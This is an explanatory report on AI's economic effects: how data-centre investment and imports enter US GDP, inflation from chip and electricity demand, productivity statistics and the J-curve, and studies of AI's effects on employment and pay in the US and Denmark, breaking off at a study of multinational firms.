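Spending on building AI raises GDP even if using AI makes no one more productive. GDP measures what a country produces, so a new data centre counts just as a new house does, even if its computers are never needed. This is how AI could add to American growth in 2025 and 2026 while most executives saw no effect on sales per employee.

### How a data centre enters GDP

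Statisticians calculate GDP by adding household, business and government spending to exports and subtracting imports. A data centre's building, computers and software all count as business investment. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP covers only domestic production, while spending on servers includes servers made abroad.

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on equipment from abroad.

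| | Investment | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Servers, chips and their installation | $65 | −$60 | $5 |
| Software | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $100 | −$60 | $40 |

If a company invests $100, including $60 for imported servers, GDP rises by $40. Subtracting imports only cancels the $60 already counted in investment, so buying the servers abroad neither raises nor lowers GDP.

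Building data centres raises US investment as well as imports, so the effect of the imports alone does not show whether AI is slowing growth. The Russian newspaper Kommersant concludes that AI is holding growth back for now in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) ("Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter"). It reports an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%.

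The national accounts also have no separate category for AI. The Census Bureau classifies data centres as offices, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* points out, and investment in computers includes ordinary office PCs. Anyone estimating AI's contribution has to choose which categories to count.

### How big the boom is

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the US spends about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Businesses would have spent some of that anyway. The amount above the 2015–2022 trend reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

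In September 2025 analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make $465 billion of capital investments in 2026, and a year later they expected $892 billion (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026, *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*). Some of that spending has little to do with AI, since servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

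Slok and colleagues estimate that AI investment will average 1.9% of GDP from 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for the railroads of 1865 to 1890 and 1.1% for the telecoms boom around 2000. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) puts the figure at 3.6% a year through 2032, which would exceed the railroads' share. Both figures depend on forecasts, and companies don't build everything they announce. Carollo and colleagues count more than $1 trillion of planned data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, but some of the gas turbines needed to power them now take more than five years to arrive, up from two.

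### How much growth the spending has added

Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, later put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero". The analyst Joseph Politano estimated that it contributed 0.2 of the year's 2.2 percentage points of growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*.

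Most of the disagreement comes from imports. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because some of those goods go to households. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results, in percentage points of annualised growth:

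| Quarter | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at a 2.1% rate in the first quarter of 2026, so AI spending accounted for about a third of growth after the subtraction and more than half before it. Both shares are somewhat too high, because the categories include software and power plants unrelated to AI.

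*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published by the investment firm Apollo in November 2026, gives a much larger figure. It credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters, or 65% of a total of roughly 2%. The 1.3 points and the 2% are cumulative, whereas official quarterly rates are the growth GDP would have if that quarter's pace lasted a year, so a quarter at 2% adds only about 0.5%. The first estimates for the first three quarters of 2026 were 2.1%, 2.2% and 3.4%, which amount to cumulative growth of about 1.9%, close to Apollo's total.

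Apollo's summary lists software and computers as the main contributors and doesn't mention subtracting imports. The size of its figure suggests that Apollo didn't subtract them. By the Fed staff's method, three quarters like the first of 2026 would add about 0.9 points before subtracting imports and 0.55 after.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, covers the last of those quarters with revised data. Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Chinn's calculation omits data centre construction, which is mostly domestic.

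Timing can distort the estimate for any single quarter. If a company imports servers in December and installs them in February, the import lowers the fourth-quarter estimate and the investment raises the first-quarter one. Total GDP is still right, because the accounts record the uninstalled servers as inventories, but the estimates by Chinn and by the Fed staff leave inventories out. Kommersant links the jump in imports in the third quarter of 2026 to a tariff on polysilicon products due in December, so some of those goods may have gone into storage.

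Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier smooths out some of this. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, makes this comparison for the second quarter of 2026. Investment in computers, software and data centres accounts for 44% of growth before subtracting imports and 36% after. Knightley adjusts imports for the rapid rise in the prices of electronic components. If the prices of imported servers rose more slowly than component prices, this adjustment understates imports and overstates AI's contribution.

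Knightley judges that the boom accounts for about a third of US growth in 2026. That is reasonable as an accounting share, but growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without AI.

### What the money and workers would have done otherwise

The whole $40 in the example is extra GDP only if the builders and electricians would otherwise have been idle. If they would have built a warehouse instead of the data centre, GDP is about the same.

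Other investment has shrunk. By Furman's figures, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of US GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending fell 22% for factories and 13% each for offices and warehouses. In the third quarter of 2026, housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% while investment in computers rose at 37.4%, according to the first estimate (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

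AI probably explains only part of the weakness in other construction. Knightley blames the fall in technology construction outside data centres on the end of a federal programme that subsidised chip factories, and the weakness in housing on high mortgage rates and prices that buyers can't afford. AI may have helped to keep mortgage rates high, since heavy borrowing and spending push up interest rates. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that many people attribute most of the past year's one-point rise in long-term rates to AI, but doubts it. Baker gives more weight to a shortage of construction workers, which deportations have made worse.

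Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how the economy would differ without the boom. The simulation assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports and that the Fed raises interest rates when the economy overheats. In the simulation, GDP was only about 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the data centres, and unemployment was about 0.1 points lower. The GDP gain works out to a little over 0.1 points of growth a year since mid-2024, when the extra spending began.

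The rise in technology shares had a similar effect, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Adding this to the simulation brings the gain in GDP to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model's estimate. The model leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

### Why the boost fades

Growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next, so investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose the rest of an economy produces $990 billion every year, and data centre investment adds the following amounts to GDP after subtracting imports.

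| Year | Data centres | GDP | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | – |
| 2 | $20 billion | $1,010 billion | +1.0% |
| 3 | $20 billion | $1,010 billion | 0% |
| 4 | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | −1.0% |

In the third year the economy builds as many data centres as in the second, so construction adds nothing to growth. In the fourth year investment falls back to its original level, which reduces growth by as much as the earlier increase raised it.

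Carollo and colleagues cite Morgan Stanley's projection that spending by the big cloud companies will rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. Spending would still grow in 2028, but by less than a sixth as much as in 2027.

In Furman's simulation, if the extra spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP expected for the end of 2026, the gain in GDP levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the spending stops and the gains in AI share prices disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a percentage point in the second, well short of a recession. Any lasting effect on growth would have to come from how people use the data centres.

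### Chips, phones and computers

Data centres compete with phone and laptop makers for the same memory chips, and chip factories take years to build. Prices for some types of memory have risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to Megan Peters, an economist at Goldman Sachs. Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* reports that US producer prices for computer storage devices rose a record 32% in the year to June 2026.

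Companies have begun to pass this on. Apple, Microsoft and Dell announced price rises of up to 25% in 2026.

Video and information processing equipment takes up a small part of household budgets, but it used to hold inflation down. Its prices fell 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019 and rose 12.2% in the year to July 2026, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). If this equipment made up 2% of spending, that swing would add almost 0.4 percentage points to inflation.

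Researchers at the Minneapolis Fed found roughly the same, and they put the effect of tariffs at 0.2 to 0.4 points. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.3% at the time. In July, Peters put AI's contribution to core inflation at just over 0.2 points and expected it to reach 0.5 by the end of the year. In a Fed staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that the price effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation, which includes food and energy. They describe the effect so far as noticeable but limited.

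Software accounts for some of AI's effect on prices. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Office subscription for the first time since launching it in 2013, citing the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. Only customers who use Copilot get more for the higher price. Estimates of AI's effect on inflation are larger in the US than elsewhere because American price indices give these products more weight. Peters expects higher memory prices to add at most 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points to inflation in the euro area, Britain, Canada and other rich economies.

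### Electricity

Data centres use about 6% of US electricity, and they could raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has to recover $600 million a year for its lines and power stations and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs are 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing grid can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility needs new lines and power stations costing $240 million a year and spreads that cost over all customers, the fixed cost rises to 7 cents.

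Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres' demand for power adds about 0.08 percentage points to US inflation through higher electricity bills, and much more in some of the states on the PJM grid, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. The Dallas Fed paper *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) projects that the boom will add between 0.04 and 0.13 points to annual inflation in 2030. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how demand affects prices.

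The main evidence against a general link between rising electricity demand and higher prices is a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. It found that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 generally had smaller price rises, which is consistent with more customers sharing the cost of the same grid. But most of that growth came before the largest data centres opened, when utilities had more spare capacity, so the study is weak evidence about places where the grid is already full. In those places, the effect on prices depends largely on whether regulators make data centres pay for the lines and power plants they need.

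## What national productivity statistics show

Building data centres can raise GDP for a few years, but over decades people get richer mainly by producing more per hour of work. American labour productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. But the pickup began before ChatGPT came out, and most economists who have looked for AI's contribution have either found a small one or been unable to tell whether there was one.

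### The American record

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3% |
| 2010s | about 1.5% |
| Since mid-2022 | about 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The first and last rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the others come from Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Recent productivity growth is well below the rate during the computer and internet boom and roughly equal to the average since 1947. It looks fast mainly because growth in the 2010s was so slow.

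An extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year still matters if it lasts, because after a decade it makes income per person about 7% higher, according to Syverson. An hour of work that produces $100 today would produce $116.05 in ten years at 1.5% growth and $124.31 at 2.2%.

In the third quarter of 2026, US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%. That one quarter supplied about half of the past year's growth. The Bureau also revised earlier years in March 2026, when it lowered its count of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but did not change output, which raised productivity growth for 2024 and 2025. In his speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) calls recognising changes in productivity growth as they happen one of policymakers'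 most fundamental challenges.

### The pickup began too early for AI

AI probably didn't start the acceleration in productivity growth, but it may have helped to keep it going. Growth picked up several months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when investment in AI was still tiny relative to the economy. Syverson points instead to the recovery from the pandemic, when Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates, which can raise productivity by moving workers to more productive firms.

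*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly, estimates that AI could have contributed 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth over a year. The estimate multiplies the increase in hours worked with AI by the gain in efficiency during those hours. The article calls this almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

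The Real-Time Population Survey gives a slightly lower figure. Between 2024 and spring 2026, the share of work hours in which Americans used AI rose by 2.2 percentage points. If AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive in those hours, a range the article takes from a review of studies, the additional use raised output by 0.3% to 0.7% over roughly two years, or about 0.2 to 0.3 points a year. If workers put only a quarter of the saved time to use, the gain is less than 0.1 points a year. The higher estimates would account for a good part of a 0.7-point pickup, but only from 2024 on.

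### Industries that use more AI

If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19, then checked whether the change was related to the sector's use of AI. Contributions rose more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

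Retail is the main exception, since its productivity accelerated sharply with little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector is risky. Retail's acceleration must have had some other cause, which could also be raising productivity growth in sectors that do use AI.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, an analysis for the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in industries with higher AI adoption. Growth was about 2 percentage points a year faster where adoption was 10 percentage points higher, and adoption accounted for 19% of the differences in growth between industries. But adoption accounted for less than 3% of the differences in how much industries contributed to the national pickup, measured by how much more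 each added to growth than it had in the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which uses far more AI.

The second result is more relevant because the first uses growth rates rather than changes in them. An industry that was already growing fast before ChatGPT therefore counts as evidence for AI. Çakır Melek and Miller add that causation could also run the other way, with fast-growing industries adopting AI sooner.

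They also found that the gains were narrow. The industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing to productivity growth on balance. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and property rental and leasing contributed the most, and had also led in the 2010s. Çakır Melek and Miller note that the gains from computers were also concentrated in a few industries at first.

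*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a San Francisco Fed briefing, compares sectors' contributions to national growth in 2006–19 and 2024–25. Of the four sectors with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more in the later period.

The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing (including data centres), looks much stronger in newer data. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But the sector's productivity has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only 6 points of the latest rise are unusual.

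The effect of those 6 points on national productivity growth depends on how the sector is weighted. Weighted by its 1.8% share of American jobs, the sector's unusual growth adds about 0.1 points. But the St. Louis Fed's figures also imply that an information worker produces about four times as much as the average worker. Weighted by output, the unusual growth adds roughly 0.4 points, which is large compared with the national pickup of 0.7 points. Some of this must come from heavy spending on servers, which raises output per worker in data centres whether or not customers benefit. The figures also cover only one year.

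Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, compared industries more formally in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). In their main model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs. The results were less robust in a second version that made a different assumption about when AI became widespread. With only a few dozen industries and three or four years of data, such assumptions can determine the results.

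### How hard people and machines are working

Unlike labour productivity, total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the equipment that firms add, but it can still mislead in the short run. A restaurant with the same cooks and ovens serves more meals when every table is full, so its TFP rises even though its cooking methods haven't improved.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series is meant to remove this effect. The Fed estimates changes in utilisation, meaning how hard staff work and how many hours a week machines run, and subtracts them from TFP growth. Nobody can observe effort directly, so the method relies largely on hours per worker, on the theory that firms with more orders both lengthen the working week and push people harder. The table gives annualised growth rates for American businesses.

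| Quarter | TFP | Utilisation | TFP after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +3.52% | +1.16% | +2.35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +1.02% | +0.72% | +0.30% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +0.18% | +2.32% | −2.13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −0.34% | +1.85% | −2.19% |

Over the four quarters, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.1% before the adjustment and fell by 0.42% after it. American firms can't have become less efficient at a rate of 2% a year in early 2026, so part of the fall is probably error in the estimates. The figures date from August 2026 and don't include the strong third quarter.

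Longer averages are more reliable. Li breaks down the 2.5% annual growth in business labour productivity since the start of 2023. More capital per worker and higher utilisation contributed 1.3 points, nearly twice as much as in 2005–22. Total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for utilisation, contributed 0.7 points, which leaves about 0.5 for a more skilled and experienced workforce. In 2005–22 labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year and adjusted TFP by 0.5%, so faster TFP growth accounts for only 0.2 points of the one-point increase. In the boom of 1996–2004, TFP grew by 2% a year.

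Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, use the same San Francisco series but find higher adjusted TFP growth since the start of 2023, at 1.16% a year. That is about the same as its ten-year average of 1.11%. The two estimates agree if the higher one stops at the end of 2025, because twelve quarters at 1.16% followed by the two bad quarters in the table average 0.69%. Six months of data can therefore lower a three-year average by about 40%. Neither estimate shows TFP growing much faster than before.

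AI could still have caused some of the capital growth, since new servers count as capital. But that growth would reflect the same investment boom, measured a second way, and would be little evidence of whether people who use AI work more efficiently.

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the San Francisco Fed, estimates the probability that the latest quarters belong to a long spell of fast US productivity growth. It uses a statistical model that identifies fast and slow spells in past data. As of late 2025, the probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP.

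The 1990s are a somewhat encouraging precedent. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP in 1996, much as it has recently, and the boom turned out to be real. The model was also unsure when given only data up to 1997. But one earlier case is weak support for a forecast, and a gap between the two measures also opens whenever firms invest heavily in something that doesn't pay off.

### Has the take-off already happened?

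Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the study of customer support agents, has made the best-known argument that AI already shows up in the national figures. He wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that new data had greatly reduced the estimate of American job growth in 2025, while GDP had held up well. The output had therefore taken fewer hours of work than previously thought, which implied that productivity grew by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that firms had finished the costly early stage of adopting AI and were beginning to benefit from it.

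The number has held up fairly well. The Bureau's first full-year figures, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, show productivity growing 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average, and 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

Critics mostly dispute whether AI is the cause. AI would produce steady output with little growth in hours, but so would firms that stop hiring and ask more of existing staff, and the San Francisco Fed's utilisation estimates suggest that many did. That spring, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). In November the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, still placed the productivity gains from AI "in the future" (Schneider,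 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

The Federal Reserve staff review published that month supports the critics. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, before the third-quarter jump, but one volatile quarter wouldn't change the point about timing. They also think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

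Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet on productivity growth in the 2020s with Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that new technology will revive growth (Marketplace, 2025). Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year over the decade. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, so about 0.8% a year from now on would be enough for him to win. The result won't settle whether AI was responsible for the growth, because growth in 2020 counts as much as growth in 2029.

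### Europe

Output per hour roughly stagnated in the euro area and Britain in 2023 and 2024, while it grew quickly in the US. European workers use AI less than Americans do, but the gap is too small to easily explain the whole difference in productivity growth. Other causes are at least as plausible. European firms paid far more for energy after Russia invaded Ukraine, and many kept staff they had little work for.

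British firms' own estimate of their productivity gain from AI works out at less than 0.2 percentage points a year. That is too small to detect in official British figures, which have been unreliable since responses to the country's labour force survey collapsed.

### The J-curve

Many economists who expect large gains from AI aren't troubled by weak TFP figures. The productivity J-curve would explain them as an early dip that occurs when a technology requires firms to redesign how they work.

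| Stage | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adopting | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

In the second stage, five workers plan new procedures and train their colleagues. Statisticians count their hours but not the value of what they create, so measured productivity falls by 5% even though the economy produces as much as before.

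In the third stage, the new procedures let each worker make 10% more. Measured output rises from 95 to 110, or almost 16%, but about a third of that rise is the earlier error reversing. Statisticians also misclassify part of the remaining gain. It is a return on the redesign, like the return on a machine, but they credit it to efficiency because they never recorded the procedures as capital. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

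The electric motor is the usual precedent, and Syverson cites Paul David's 1990 article on it, "The Dynamo and the Computer". A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first used electricity to turn the same shaft, which saved little. The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. Factories could then put machines in the order the work required, spread out on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the others, but owners first had to put up new buildings and learn new methods. By David's figures, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

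Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan built the J-curve into a model of the US economy. In the model, a technology that could eventually raise TFP by 1% leads firms to invest about 7% more in training and reorganisation straight away, and measured TFP falls by about 0.4%. They see today's heavy investment and ordinary TFP growth as consistent with the early part of the curve.

The investment boom is also consistent with AI doing very little. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan model a case in which firms prepare for a breakthrough that never comes. At first, the firms invest much as they would if the breakthrough were going to arrive. When it doesn't, they have overinvested and cut back, and output falls below where it would have been without the boom.

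One way to test the J-curve explanation now is to estimate how much uncounted investment it requires. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, uncounted investment has to rise by about 1% of GDP in that year. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan put normal American investment in training and organisation at 5% of GDP, so it would have to rise by a fifth. That seems a lot when most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The J-curve could be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth, but it seems unlikely to be hiding a boom.

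A second test of the J-curve explanation is to follow individual firms. If it is right, firms that reorganised first should fall behind similar firms for a while and then overtake them. If they fall behind and stay there, or if firms that only bought subscriptions do just as well, the explanation is wrong.

The national figures will take longer. Once firms stop increasing what they spend on reorganising, measured TFP growth should rise well above its usual rate of about 1% a year. If that spending levels off and TFP growth still hasn't risen several years later, the theory has failed for AI. It is hard to know how long to wait, but work by Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that statistics can understate productivity for more than a decade after a technology arrives, which for generative AI could mean until the mid-2030s.

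## Total employment, layoffs and pay

Neither national productivity figures nor the US unemployment rate shows whether AI is causing job losses. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), but a low national rate can hide losses in a few occupations. Economists have therefore looked for falling employment where exposure to AI is highest, and most have found no broad decline. Their tests would miss several kinds of harm, including jobs that firms never fill.

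### Tests for economy-wide job loss

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the most vulnerable occupations should employ fewer people if AI were automating jobs at scale. They found that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT came out. The lab's October 2026 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix had changed somewhat, but the change did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

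A simple way to measure such a change is to add up how much each occupation's share of workers has moved and halve the total. Suppose 10% of workers are programmers, 20% work in offices and 70% do other jobs, and a few years later the shares are 8%, 18% and 74%. The changes add up to 8 points, so 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. This measure would rise if programming jobs collapsed. It would not change if employers cut every occupation by the same proportion, gave everyone fewer hours or replaced junior programmers with senior ones.

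Unemployment insurance claims in California measure job loss more directly. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues sort claims by how exposed the person's previous occupation was to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The average for the three months to September fell by 4% or 9%, depending on the measure of exposure.

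Unemployment claims from college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026, while claims from workers with low exposure followed their earlier trend. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were particularly high in the information and professional services sectors. These claims are the clearest sign of rising job loss in exposed sectors. AI would probably affect these workers first, but technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and the claims data can't separate these causes.

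Unemployment claims also miss firms that shrink by not hiring. If 15% of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a year for other jobs or retirement and it replaces none of them, it ends the year with 850 employees without laying anyone off. Graduates who have never had a job and freelancers usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

Surveys that ask people whether they are looking for work do include those groups, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that they can miss a gap in unemployment of less than about one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of the American labour force is about 42 million people, so AI could put around 400,000 of them out of work without the gap becoming clear. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment even among new graduates in summer 2026.

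Other studies also show no broad loss of jobs. Chicago Fed researchers found that employment had grown overall since 2019 in the occupations where AI is most applicable, although that period includes three years before ChatGPT. In Germany, total employment is stable, according to the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026). According to Smith's (2026) summary, the Stanford payroll study found no widespread displacement, despite its results for young workers.

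### Danish workers who used AI

These tests compare occupations, so they can't show whether the people and firms that use AI fare differently. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024, inviting 115,000 people and getting about 25,000 complete responses each time. Respondents worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They then matched the responses to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

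By then about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and trained people, 93% had used them and 28% used them daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

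People who used chatbots earned more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not. The gap existed before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have caused it.

When Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared how the two groups' records had changed since then, they found essentially no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily chatbot users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people who had taken on new AI-related tasks. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from hours elsewhere. Among users, 97.7% said AI had not affected their earnings.

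Chatbots did change their users' work. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 18% of users had entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% in workplaces that did not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure its use was ethical and followed the rules, and another quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some of this work was not needed before AI. Teachers, for example, now try to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported additional work because of the technology.

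Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. This link was strongest in IT support and office work, and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of formal training. Chatbots may therefore help people do jobs for which they lack experience, though people who have just started a new job may also have more use for a chatbot. Users who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The move to a better-paid occupation explains only 3 of those points. The gap probably overstates AI's role, because people often get a raise when they change jobs.

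The worker survey covered only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it would miss someone who lost a job in 2023 and left the field. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard followed people who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and found no loss of hours where employers encouraged chatbots. Comparing users with non-users would also miss an effect on both groups, for instance if firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. But the 11 occupations' share of Danish hours and earnings remained stable at 20%, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

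The study's bigger limitation is that its records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common in offices. It is good evidence about the first two years of chatbots but much weaker evidence about 2026.

### Smaller Danish firms that hired less

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer study from Denmark's central bank, reached a different result. It compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that reported not using it. The study estimated each firm's growth path from its employment in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm's employment departed from that path.

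| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment | No difference, with effects above 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Pay | No difference | No difference |

The whole decline in employment came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. These firms mostly reduced hiring rather than laying people off. Employment in exposed occupations at adopting firms fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

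The additional year of data can't explain the whole disagreement, because the gap was already 6% after two years. The studies also define adopters differently, and small firms may respond more strongly than the average workplace. The growth paths could be misleading too, because they are based on two years when many firms were rebounding from the pandemic. If a firm grew by 8% a year in 2021 and 2022 and then returned to a normal 4%, it would be about 7% below its projected path two years later even if AI had no effect. The comparison with non-adopters corrects for this only if their growth was equally inflated, but firms that were quick to try AI may have been growing unusually fast.

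Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm may both use AI and hire less because it plans to stay small. They found that the decline barely affected total Danish employment, because the shrinking firms employ too few people to change it much. AI adoption explained only about a quarter of the jobs lost in AI-exposed industries.

### Multinational companies in 41 countries

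The broadest study of firms that adopt AI points to more jobs overall, mostly for senior staff. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its advertisements mentioned work with generative AI.

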